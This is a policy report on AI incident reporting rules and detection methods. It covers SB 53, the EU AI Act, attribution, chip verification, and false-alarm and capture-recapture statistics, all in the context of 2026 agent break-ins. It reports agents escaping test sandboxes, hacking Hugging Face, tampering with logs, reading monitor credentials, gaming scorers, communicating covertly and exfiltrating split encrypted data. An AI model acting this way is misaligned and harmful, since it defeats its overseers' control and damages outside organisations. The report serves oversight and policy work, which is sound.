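The visa applications are the easiest to judge under the harm-based laws, because officials processed none of them and nobody was hurt. The federal guidance is harder to apply. The model sent false information to an outside party, which its operator presumably never wanted, but people could argue about whether an incomplete web form is "significant".

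In the weights case, California's clause about weights doesn't apply, because nobody died or was injured. But a false label on a transfer is a deceptive technique, so the developer would have to decide whether the attempt demonstrated a materially higher risk of something like 50 deaths, and careful lawyers could easily disagree about that. Under the federal guidance, the classification depends on how far the agent got. It is a control incident if the false label defeated a control, but it would be a near miss if the network had refused the connection straight away.

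### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

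The wording of the Act mostly supports them. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the deception clause, where the answer is less obvious. Agents tried to tamper with logs, and they read the credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the state would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and METR published most of these details, so it can't have taken full account of them.

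Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI had also opposed it, but by 24 August 2026 was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to convene experts on changes to the law. One proposal would extend the definition of "critical safety incident" to loss of control of the kind seen at Hugging Face (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). California published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November.

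### Why the EU's position is disputed

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but that doesn't show it was required to. A company may report out of caution, and the Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The case against a duty to report rests on the Act's definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and it's hard to identify a fundamental-rights obligation that anyone breached. The criterion most likely to apply is "serious harm to property". Hennis considers it the only arguable criterion for a smaller incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board, and concludes that the incident falls well short of it. The Hugging Face incident is a stronger case because agents ran their own programs on its servers and took private code, but whether that amounts to serious harm to property is still an open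 question.

The case for a duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches relies on documents with less legal force than the Act. The Code of Practice lists these breaches among the events to report, with a five-day deadline, and Commission guidelines also treat them as serious incidents. But the Code is voluntary and the guidelines aren't binding, so a company could argue in court that neither can widen the definition legislators wrote.

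Some lawyers also object that an exemption for research may put this kind of testing outside the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. If the exemption applies to it, the Act would be weakest for the models that companies run with the fewest safeguards.

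The Commission hasn't ruled on any of this. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The formal stage doesn't seem to have started, since Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

### Waiting for harm or counting near misses

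A harm trigger has the advantage of clarity. A company usually knows whether someone has died, and a court can check. It also keeps the number of reports small, which matters to an agency that has to read them all. (SB 53 obliges the Office of Emergency Services to review every report that a developer submits.)

But a harm trigger comes late by design. However short its deadline, it would have given OpenAI no reason to tell anyone in the weeks between the time its staff first noticed the problem and the break-in. It also misses dangerous events that cause no harm only because of luck.

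*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, argues for extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Other developers can't learn from these failures if nobody has to report them. The brief argues that the public learned of the recent incidents through companies' own disclosures, outside researchers, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

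Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. California already requires some reporting on internal use. Its incident form has to record whether an incident involved such use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. The main obstacle in California is therefore the level of harm required before an incident must be reported. In Europe, where the research exemption is in dispute, internal use may be the bigger gap.

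The main objection to a near-miss duty is that it would be vague and would flood regulators with reports. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled where to draw the line between an incident and a near miss, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. They also warn that large volumes of alerts already heavily burden the people who check them. In the hospital study mentioned earlier, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody. At roughly that rate, a rule covering both harmless and harmful events would bring in more than five times as many reports as one covering only harmful events.

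Frontier developers disclose few incidents, though, so five times as many reports may still be manageable. The executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. Even the higher figure is only about five per company per month. The volume would become unmanageable if companies reported flagged cases before reviewing them. Anthropic's first automated pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and its review of them confirmed four serious cases. A vague duty backed by fines would give companies a reason to report far more than they do now, to be safe.

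Industry has a different approach to less serious events. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents frontier developers, separates formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing, in which a developer might informally brief an agency about a new capability or early findings from its own tests. Voluntary sharing is less burdensome and can happen earlier. But developers' record in 2026 isn't encouraging. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

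Instead of basing the duty to report on harm or near misses, a law could require a report when an agent takes a specific action, such as entering an outside organisation's system without permission or disabling a monitor. Investigators can check logs for such actions without estimating how bad things might have become. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident and all four of Anthropic's break-ins. It would still miss OpenAI's earliest warning sign unless it also covered an agent reaching the internet without permission, and each such addition brings in more trivial cases. California's proposal to include loss-of-control incidents is a step towards this approach, though much depends on how legislators define "loss of control".

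California has a particular reason to settle this soon under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to better inform later policy. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must compile an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definition, the first summary would not have to mention any of the 2026 break-ins.

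## What a global system would need to detect, and where the signs appear

A duty to report covers only what somebody has noticed, and the developers noticed none of the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims while they were under way. A shared international system would therefore have to help with detection as well as set deadlines. It would need to look for five rather different things:

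- agents acting outside the limits their operators set
- criminals or states using AI for cyberattacks or weapons
- theft of a frontier model's weights
- secret training of powerful models, in breach of a law or treaty
- slow harms, spread over so many people and organisations that no single operator sees them

Existing work on monitoring doesn't cover the whole list. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories for NIST, including whether a system still works as intended, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, and how it affects people on a large scale. But the paper covers only systems already at least partly in use, while all five break-ins happened during tests. It also leaves out broad social indicators, where some slow harms would first show up.

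### Six places to look

An AI agent is a model wrapped in software, running on a machine, connected to a network and holding accounts. Each of these leaves records, and so does whatever system the agent acts on. The Hugging Face break-in left traces in all six places, though no single organisation held them all.

An agent's own text is the most direct evidence of what it is trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and whoever runs them can store it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the reasoning monitor that the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI tested the monitor on an attack that the company already understood. Anthropic's comparable monitors missed the PyPI case. Written reasoning may also become less reliable as evidence as models improve.

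The software around the model gives it instructions and tools and returns the tools' results. Without records of that software, the model's text can mislead. If a coding agent leaves a bug in place, it may have ignored the error messages, or the software may never have passed them on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) would add records of what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, and of which tasks agents delegate to each other. The memory records matter because an attacker can plant a false instruction there long before that instruction does any damage.

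Logs on the host machine show which programs run and with what privileges. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to take full control of the machine hosting their sandbox. A sensor on the host can detect that kind of change regardless of what the model writes, and OpenAI has since been adding such sensors. An agent that controls a machine can also alter its logs, so a copy has to be stored somewhere the agent can't reach.

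Network records show which machines contact which. They are less useful when an intruder blends into normal traffic, as OpenAI's agents did. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, so the agents relayed requests through an internal server that stores software packages. Once inside Hugging Face, they ran a program that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which would have looked like one of the company's machines reading one of its own pages.

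OpenAI finally began investigating when one of its security tools detected unusual calls to the systems that manage identities and permissions. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Monitoring accounts and credentials works the same way for human and AI intruders, and nobody has to read a conversation to do it. But it can miss an intruder using a valid stolen credential, because the activity looks like the rightful owner's, and the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset.

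The victim's own logs show the damage. Hugging Face used AI to analyze a record of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, which would usually take days. The company could list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys, but it couldn't tell whose agents had broken in.

### Agents, attackers and thieves

An agent that strays usually leaves the fullest records, because its operator controls the model, the software and the machine and doesn't want to hide anything from itself. But those records are hard to interpret. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April and first posted a message there on 12 May, two months before the break-in. The message only asked for a file that was missing from a test. It mattered because agents in separate tests weren't supposed to be able to communicate, and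 someone reading one transcript at a time could easily miss that they were doing so.

In a submission to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that monitoring agents one by one can't detect what they do as a group. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented a "religion", hired people and created malware, although nobody had designed any of them to.

When people use AI to attack others, the evidence is more scattered. The company that hosts the model (the vendor) holds the prompts and account details, the attacker controls the software and the machine, and the victim sees only what arrives. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several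 Mexican government bodies. In the Mexican case, each vendor's logs presumably held only part of the operation. In a romance scam, the evidence can also be split among victims, since one agent may talk to hundreds of people who each see only their own conversation.

A vendor that looks only at its own model's text will also struggle to tell attackers from defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

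Weapons are even harder to detect, because there may be no victim for a long time. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen leaves a record of the conversation with the vendor and perhaps, months later, an order with a laboratory supplier. The vendor can't see the order, and the supplier has no reason to know about the conversation. If the person runs the model on their own computer, the only trace may be the order.

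Almost all the signs of weight theft appear at the developer. Someone opens the store that holds the weights, uses a credential at an odd hour or sends out a very large file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. An alarm for large transfers won't be enough by itself. During the Hugging Face break-in, an agent took a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and posted them in a public dataset. Model weights are vastly bigger, but a patient thief could use the same method, and an insider might carry them out on a drive. The thief can then run the model privately, where the developer can't monitor it.

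### Tying an action to a model and its operator

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face described the intrusion in detail but couldn't say which model had carried it out, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight. Chocron and colleagues use the term "agent attribution" for the missing step, which is working out which operator deployed the agent behind an observed action. The victim can't do this alone because it doesn't know which account was used, and the vendor can't because it doesn't know what the agent did outside its systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link only by comparing their findings, when the same stolen credentials, outside storage account and OpenAI server name appeared in both investigations.

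Without attribution, a victim can repair its own systems but can't ask anyone to switch the agent off. Governments may also respond to the wrong adversary. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent.

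*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's national identity layer for agents, argues that watching an agent's actions doesn't establish who is legally responsible for them. For actions such as fraud, it calls for a reliable way to trace the action to a specific legal person, with due process controlling who may trace it.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves of the evidence. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive marker in something the agent is about to read, for example a made-up reference code in a reply to a support message. The body notes the time and asks vendors to search their logs for the marker within a narrow window. A match identifies the session and the account, without requiring every agent to carry an identity all the time.

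A careful attacker could have software rewrite incoming text and strip out odd codes. To counter this, the researchers use markers based on meaning, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, which an attacker can't remove without also removing what the agent needs to do its job. In their experiments, the simple codes worked almost perfectly against operators who weren't hiding, and the meaning-based markers still worked when operators tried to evade them.

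The method might have shortened Hugging Face's search, since the agents were reading datasets on its platform. But OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' logs. The method also depends on an honest vendor and on reaching the agent while it is still active. It doesn't cover models that people run on their own hardware.

Investigators may also be unable to tell who is responsible for an intrusion. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network log in which an intruder identifies itself as a version of Claude. The log wouldn't show that Anthropic had sent the agent, which might have passed parts of the work to models from other companies. An attacker may also have hijacked someone else's agent, in which case the account could belong to the victim.

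Organisations may also delete logs before they discover a break-in. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's rules for high-risk systems, when they take effect, will require organisations to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short to catch a slow compromise. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, by which time a company that deleted transcripts after six months would have had none left from the break-in to search.

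Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they doubt that investigators could keep up if agents produced incidents at machine speed.

### Why chips are countable

When a developer trains a frontier model in secret, there are no victims or outside users to report a problem. But the training requires thousands of specialised chips running for months. Few companies can make these chips, and somebody has to ship, house, power and cool them.

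Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for hidden data centres. These sites may be hard to find, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several of them. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch from the factory onwards.

To show that nobody is breaking an agreement, inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of chips are what their owners claim and that there are no undeclared uses, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). No single method does both well.

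| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips exist and who should have them | Feasible, but only as good as the reports and the controls on smuggling |
| Site inspections and cameras | That declared chips are present and stay where they are | Ready, given physical access |
| Satellite imagery | That a large site exists where nobody declared one | Ready, but only a supplement |
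| On-chip location check | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| On-chip activity records | What a chip has been running | Basic security features exist; the rest needs research |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs research and new devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips are doing more work than their owner declared | Needs research and new devices |
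| Partial re-running | Whether a declared job really gives the claimed result | Needs research and a data centre that all sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Ready, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Potentially any breach, including hidden sites | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The location check relies on the speed of light. Servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

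Partial re-running works like a tax audit. A data centre's operator declares the jobs its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs pieces of them elsewhere and compares the results. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

For example, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm how the owner used 7 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations (the threshold in California's SB 53) takes about 70 million chip-hours. The unexplained 200,000 are about 0.3% of that. A gap this size at one data centre is of little concern, but 29 data centres with the same gap every month could together finish the run in a year.

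Baker and colleagues combine the stronger methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors backed by re-running, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology and could provide some assurance with little preparation. Some chips already have security features such as secure boot, which checks the software a chip starts with. But Baker and colleagues expect states could bypass the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

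The layers available soonest depend on people. A whistleblower programme works only if somebody involved is willing to talk, and members of a small, loyal team might not be. Satellite images and open-source information would only support the six layers, since a picture of a building can't show what the chips inside are doing.

### What the chip count misses

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of chips used for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. It would miss any activity below that scale. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so a treaty might have to cover fairly small sites. They suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little bandwidth, but couldn't efficiently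 join a training run elsewhere. More efficient training methods make the problem worse because the same training then needs fewer chips.

Chip monitoring also reveals very little about what a finished model does. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, even a perfect chip register would have recorded nothing unusual. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that rules based on computing power can't account for agents, and that an agent's autonomy, tools and setting are better guides to risk.

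Open-weight models running locally are the largest gap, because developers can't see how they are used and they may need far too few chips for chip monitoring to detect. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Victims' logs and the networks the worm passed through would still hold some evidence of such an attack, but no vendor could suspend an account to stop it.

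Open-weight models leave a smaller monitoring gap than their name suggests, because many people use them through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which keep logs much as OpenAI or Anthropic would. A global system could include those companies, but it would become a very different kind of system if it also covered everyone with a capable computer.

### Harm spread too thinly to see

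Automated monitors miss many incidents even in the settings they suit best. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms.

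Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of software. Such tools can detect a slow server, but a wrong answer often goes undetected until a user notices it.

The 38.3% comes from failures at one company in the early years of the technology, mostly poor performance or failed deployments, so it doesn't measure the share of AI harms that automated monitors miss. But outages are about the easiest failures for a monitor to detect. If people had to report more than a third of these failures, monitors are unlikely to do better with a lender's model that quietly gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes.

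Nobody is well placed to see that kind of harm. The applicant sees one refusal, the lender sees a model that works as intended, and the developer may not know that the lender uses it. Sidhu and colleagues note that signals can be scattered across cloud providers, developers and the companies that build products on their models, so no single organisation sees them all.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because some cases of a disease never reach them and the rest reach them late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI incidents. A rise in incident reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. If reports about a product double in a year while its use triples, the rate of reports per use has fallen by a third.

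Abraham and colleagues make three corrections to the raw count. They estimate how many recent incidents haven't been reported yet, divide by some measure of use, and adjust for public attention. They then place each type of harm in one of six phases:

1. no evidence that it has occurred
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. endemic, without effective controls
5. endemic, but controlled
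6. rare and controlled

A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. The phases are meant to guide policy, so a rare harm might call for early-warning monitoring and a spreading one for mandatory reports or audits.

The researchers tried this on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and distance driven, which provides a check on the press-based data. The AI Incident Database had 75 relevant incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. 57% of the months had none, and the average delay before a report was 170 days. The data were too sparse and late for the statistical model to identify the phase reliably by itself. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should judge the phase, using the model's output as one input.

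Fraud using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) was harder to assess because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. As a stand-in, the researchers counted the "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight popular deepfake tools. This count roughly reflects programmers' interest in the tools but is a poor measure of how much criminals use them. The analysis suggested a lasting shift to a higher level of incidents, unlike the repeated rises and recoveries it found for self-driving cars.

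This approach is probably the best available way to find harms that grow slowly but do get reported. It can't find a harm that produces no reports, and Abraham and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence in the first phase doesn't show that there is no harm. To detect the postcode case, someone would have to sample the lender's decisions and compare them by area. Public health researchers do something equivalent when they test a sample of the population instead of waiting for sick people to see a doctor.

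### Threats against layers

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Clear" and "some" describe how much evidence a threat normally leaves in that place. "Unwatched" means signs probably exist, but nobody who would raise the alarm looks for them routinely.

| Where to look | Straying agents | AI-aided attacks | Stolen weights | Secret training | Slow harms | What it reveals about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
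| Model's outputs and reasoning | Clear | Clear if hosted, unwatched if local | Some | Unwatched | Some | Most: whole conversations |
| Surrounding software | Clear | Unwatched | Some | Unwatched | Unwatched | A lot: instructions, files, the agent's memory |
| Host machine | Clear | Unwatched | Clear | Unwatched | None | Some: logins and files |
| Network | Some | Some | Some | Unwatched | None | A lot: who contacts whom, and when |
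| Accounts and credentials | Clear | Some | Clear | None | None | A lot: names, payments, working hours |
| Victim's own records | Clear | Clear | None | None | Unwatched | Some: customers and staff |
| Chips and data centres | None | None | None | Some | None | Little |
| Staff who speak up | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little, except about the informant |
| Pooled incident reports | Some | Some | None | None | Some | Little, if names are removed |

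Most of the unwatched cells for attacks and secret training are places that the wrongdoer controls, such as an attacker's laptop or an undeclared data centre. More monitoring of law-abiding companies would not reach these places. The unwatched cells for slow harms are in organisations such as lenders and hospitals, which already hold the records and could compare them if someone gave them a reason to.

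The records most useful against straying agents and attackers also reveal the most about ordinary users. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, identified a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to work on monitoring and logging, but its road map sets no deadlines.

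## False alarms, missed threats and unreported incidents

A monitoring system can raise an alarm about something harmless or miss something dangerous. Better detectors make both mistakes less often, but when dangerous cases are very rare, even an excellent detector's alarms are mostly false because it examines so much harmless activity.

### How to read an alarm

Four numbers describe how a detector performs:

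- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake.
- The base rate is the share of dangerous cases among everything it examines.
- The predictive value is the share of its alarms that are right.

People often confuse sensitivity with predictive value. If a detector flags 99% of dangerous users, it sounds as though 99% of the people it flags are dangerous, and that can be wildly wrong. Bayes' formula gives the predictive value from the other three numbers:

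predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts the true alarms and the bottom line counts all the alarms.

Suppose an AI company has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That would produce 99 true alarms and about 1 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 10,000 would be right.

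The company then asks its staff to review every alarm. Suppose they keep 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. The list still has about 89 dangerous users on it, along with roughly 10,000 harmless people. The detector missed one dangerous user, and the reviewers wrongly cleared about ten more. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every alarm takes about 167,000 hours, a year's work for around 95 people.

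Now suppose the company applies the same detector to 10,000 high-risk agent runs, such as tests of hacking ability, and 100 of those runs are bad. It gets 99 true alarms and about 10 false ones.

| | All users | All users, after human review | High-risk agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 1 billion | About 1 million alarms | 10,000 |
| Dangerous cases among them | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| True alarms | 99 | About 89 | 99 |
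| False alarms | About 1 million | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 113 | 10 in 11 |

The detector is equally accurate for users and agent runs. In both settings, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 990, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. This raises the odds from about 1:10,000,000 to about 1:10,000 for a user, and from 1:99 to 10:1 for an agent run.

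A base rate of 1% is high, even for risky tests. Anthropic's July review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If each break-in is counted as one run (one involved four), the invented detector would have raised about 141 false alarms and three true ones. About one alarm in 48 would have been right, but a small team could check all 144 in a few days. The number of false alarms can therefore matter as much as the predictive value.

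The detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million for half the alarms from a search of all users to be right. Proving that it had reached that rate would also be hard, because testers would need about 30 million harmless cases without a false alarm to be reasonably confident.

### When a mostly wrong alarm is still worth having

This is a strong argument for watching narrow, risky activity before whole populations, but searching a whole population may still sometimes be worthwhile. A rare catastrophe might be bad enough to justify a very burdensome search, and the harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. A million false alarms may be tolerable if each only triggers a second automated check, but 10,000 would be a serious problem if each led to a call to the police.

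Narrow monitoring also misses anything outside the area it covers. The 100 dangerous users in the example may never start a high-risk agent run on the company's servers, and neither search would find a person using an open-weight model at home. Someone also has to decide which runs are high-risk before the detector looks at them, which is fairly easy for a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off but much harder for an ordinary conversation about chemistry.

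The example overstates how well mass screening works because it assumes that dangerous people behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. Attackers can learn what triggers the detector and avoid it, so a detector with 99% sensitivity in testing may catch a much smaller share of threats in use. There is no reason to expect the false-positive rate to fall as well, because harmless users aren't trying to avoid detection.

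The example also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. Both might well wrongly take a novelist's questions about poison for a threat. Similarly, in the PyPI case, Claude's false belief that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic's reasoning monitors, so adding a second check of that kind would have helped very little.

### Error rates in practice

Automated scanning of private messages is probably the closest existing parallel to screening every AI conversation. A 2021 EU regulation temporarily exempted messaging services from parts of the EU's privacy rules so that they could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. It required the European Commission to report on whether the scanning was proportionate and whether better technology was reducing false positives.

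In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a critic, quotes the Commission as writing in its 2025 report that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Breyer adds that the Commission couldn't link the scanning to convictions, and that the detection technologies had significant error rates. The exemption has since expired, but four large internet companies said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* (2026).

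Even a published error rate can be ambiguous. An "error rate of 1%" could mean that 1% of harmless messages trigger an alarm, which would be 10 million false alarms for every billion harmless messages. It could also mean that 1% of alarms are wrong, which would be excellent. Companies may count an error only when a user appeals successfully, which leaves out everyone who didn't appeal or never learned of the alarm.

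The outcome of a case doesn't reliably show whether the report was a false alarm. When a bank reports a suspicious transaction and no prosecution follows, the customer may be innocent, or the police may not have had time to investigate. Counting all such reports as false alarms would overstate the error rate, and counting none would understate it.

Message scanning can also be easier than monitoring AI. Checking a file against a list of known illegal images is a fairly precise task, whereas detecting someone who plans to build a weapon requires judging what a conversation means.

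A broad first filter can leave a lot of material for the next stage to review. In Anthropic's search of its old transcripts, the first pass flagged 1.9% of them, or about 2.3 million transcripts for each serious case that the later review confirmed. The first pass looked for signs of internet access rather than break-ins, so most of its flags weren't false alarms in the strict sense.

Missed cases are harder to measure because nobody has a list of them. Anthropic's July search found three of the four break-ins now known, so its sensitivity was 75%, or lower if other break-ins remain undiscovered. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only four cases.

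Reviewers can estimate how many cases a detector misses by thoroughly examining a random sample of the ones it didn't flag. This works well for common faults. If they find errors in 20 of 10,000 unflagged transcripts, about 0.2% of all unflagged transcripts probably contain one. But random sampling is unlikely to find rare disasters. If there were four break-ins among 481 million transcripts, a random sample of a million would have only about a 1% chance of including any. Developers have to test the detector with staged attacks instead, and it may still miss kinds of attack that nobody thought to stage.

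### Estimating what nobody reported

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many incidents occur, including unreported ones. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. For incidents, two reporting channels take the place of the two catches.

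Suppose a regulator receives 60 incident reports in a year, a hospital association receives 40, and 12 incidents appear in both sets. The regulator has heard about 12 of the association's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it hears about 30% of all incidents, its 60 reports imply a total of 200:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the two channels know about 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12). The other 112 reached neither.

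The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. The estimated total would have been 300 with eight shared incidents and 150 with sixteen. With numbers this small, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes the channels are independent, meaning that an incident recorded in one is no more likely than any other incident to appear in the second. This assumption fails when channels draw on the same news. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both rely heavily on press coverage, so a widely reported story is likely to enter both. Suppose shared sources raise the overlap in the example from 12 to 24. The estimated total falls to 100, and the estimated number of unseen incidents falls from 112 to 24, although the actual number of incidents has not changed.

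The estimate is also too low if some incidents are more conspicuous than others. A fatal crash will probably reach both channels, while biased credit scoring may reach neither. The estimate of 200 excludes any incident that has no chance of reaching either channel.

Other problems push the estimate up. If one channel mainly serves hospitals and the other mainly serves banks, few incidents will appear in both, even if each receives reports of nearly every incident in its own sector. Removing names and dates from reports to protect people can also prevent staff from recognising that two reports describe the same event. If they spot only six of the twelve matches, the estimate doubles to 400.

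The break-ins of 2026 would be poorly suited to this calculation because each discovery helped lead to the next. It would be better to compare the break-ins developers found by reviewing their own logs with those that outside organisations detected independently. Someone would still have to match the two lists, which was difficult even for the Hugging Face break-in alone.

### How the US counts bird strikes

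In aviation, unusually, researchers have estimated how much a reporting system misses, and repeated the estimate as the system improved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to it.

That figure covers 2009 to 2013, and only airports with the certificate that the FAA requires for most scheduled passenger flights. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2014*, gives estimates for other periods and flights as well:

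| Period | Strikes covered | Estimated share reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2004 | Those in the records of three certificated airports and three airlines | 11–21% |
| 2004–2008 | All civil aircraft at certificated airports | 39% |
| 2004–2008 | Commercial aircraft at certificated airports | 79% |
| 2009–2013 | All civil aircraft at certificated airports | 47% |
| 2009–2013 | Commercial aircraft at certificated airports | 91% |

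Including private and business aircraft at the same airports cuts the latest estimate from 91% to 47%. At smaller airports that serve mainly private aircraft, the share was below 5% in the 1990s and early 2000s. An AI reporting system could also look more complete than it is if someone measured it only at the largest developers.

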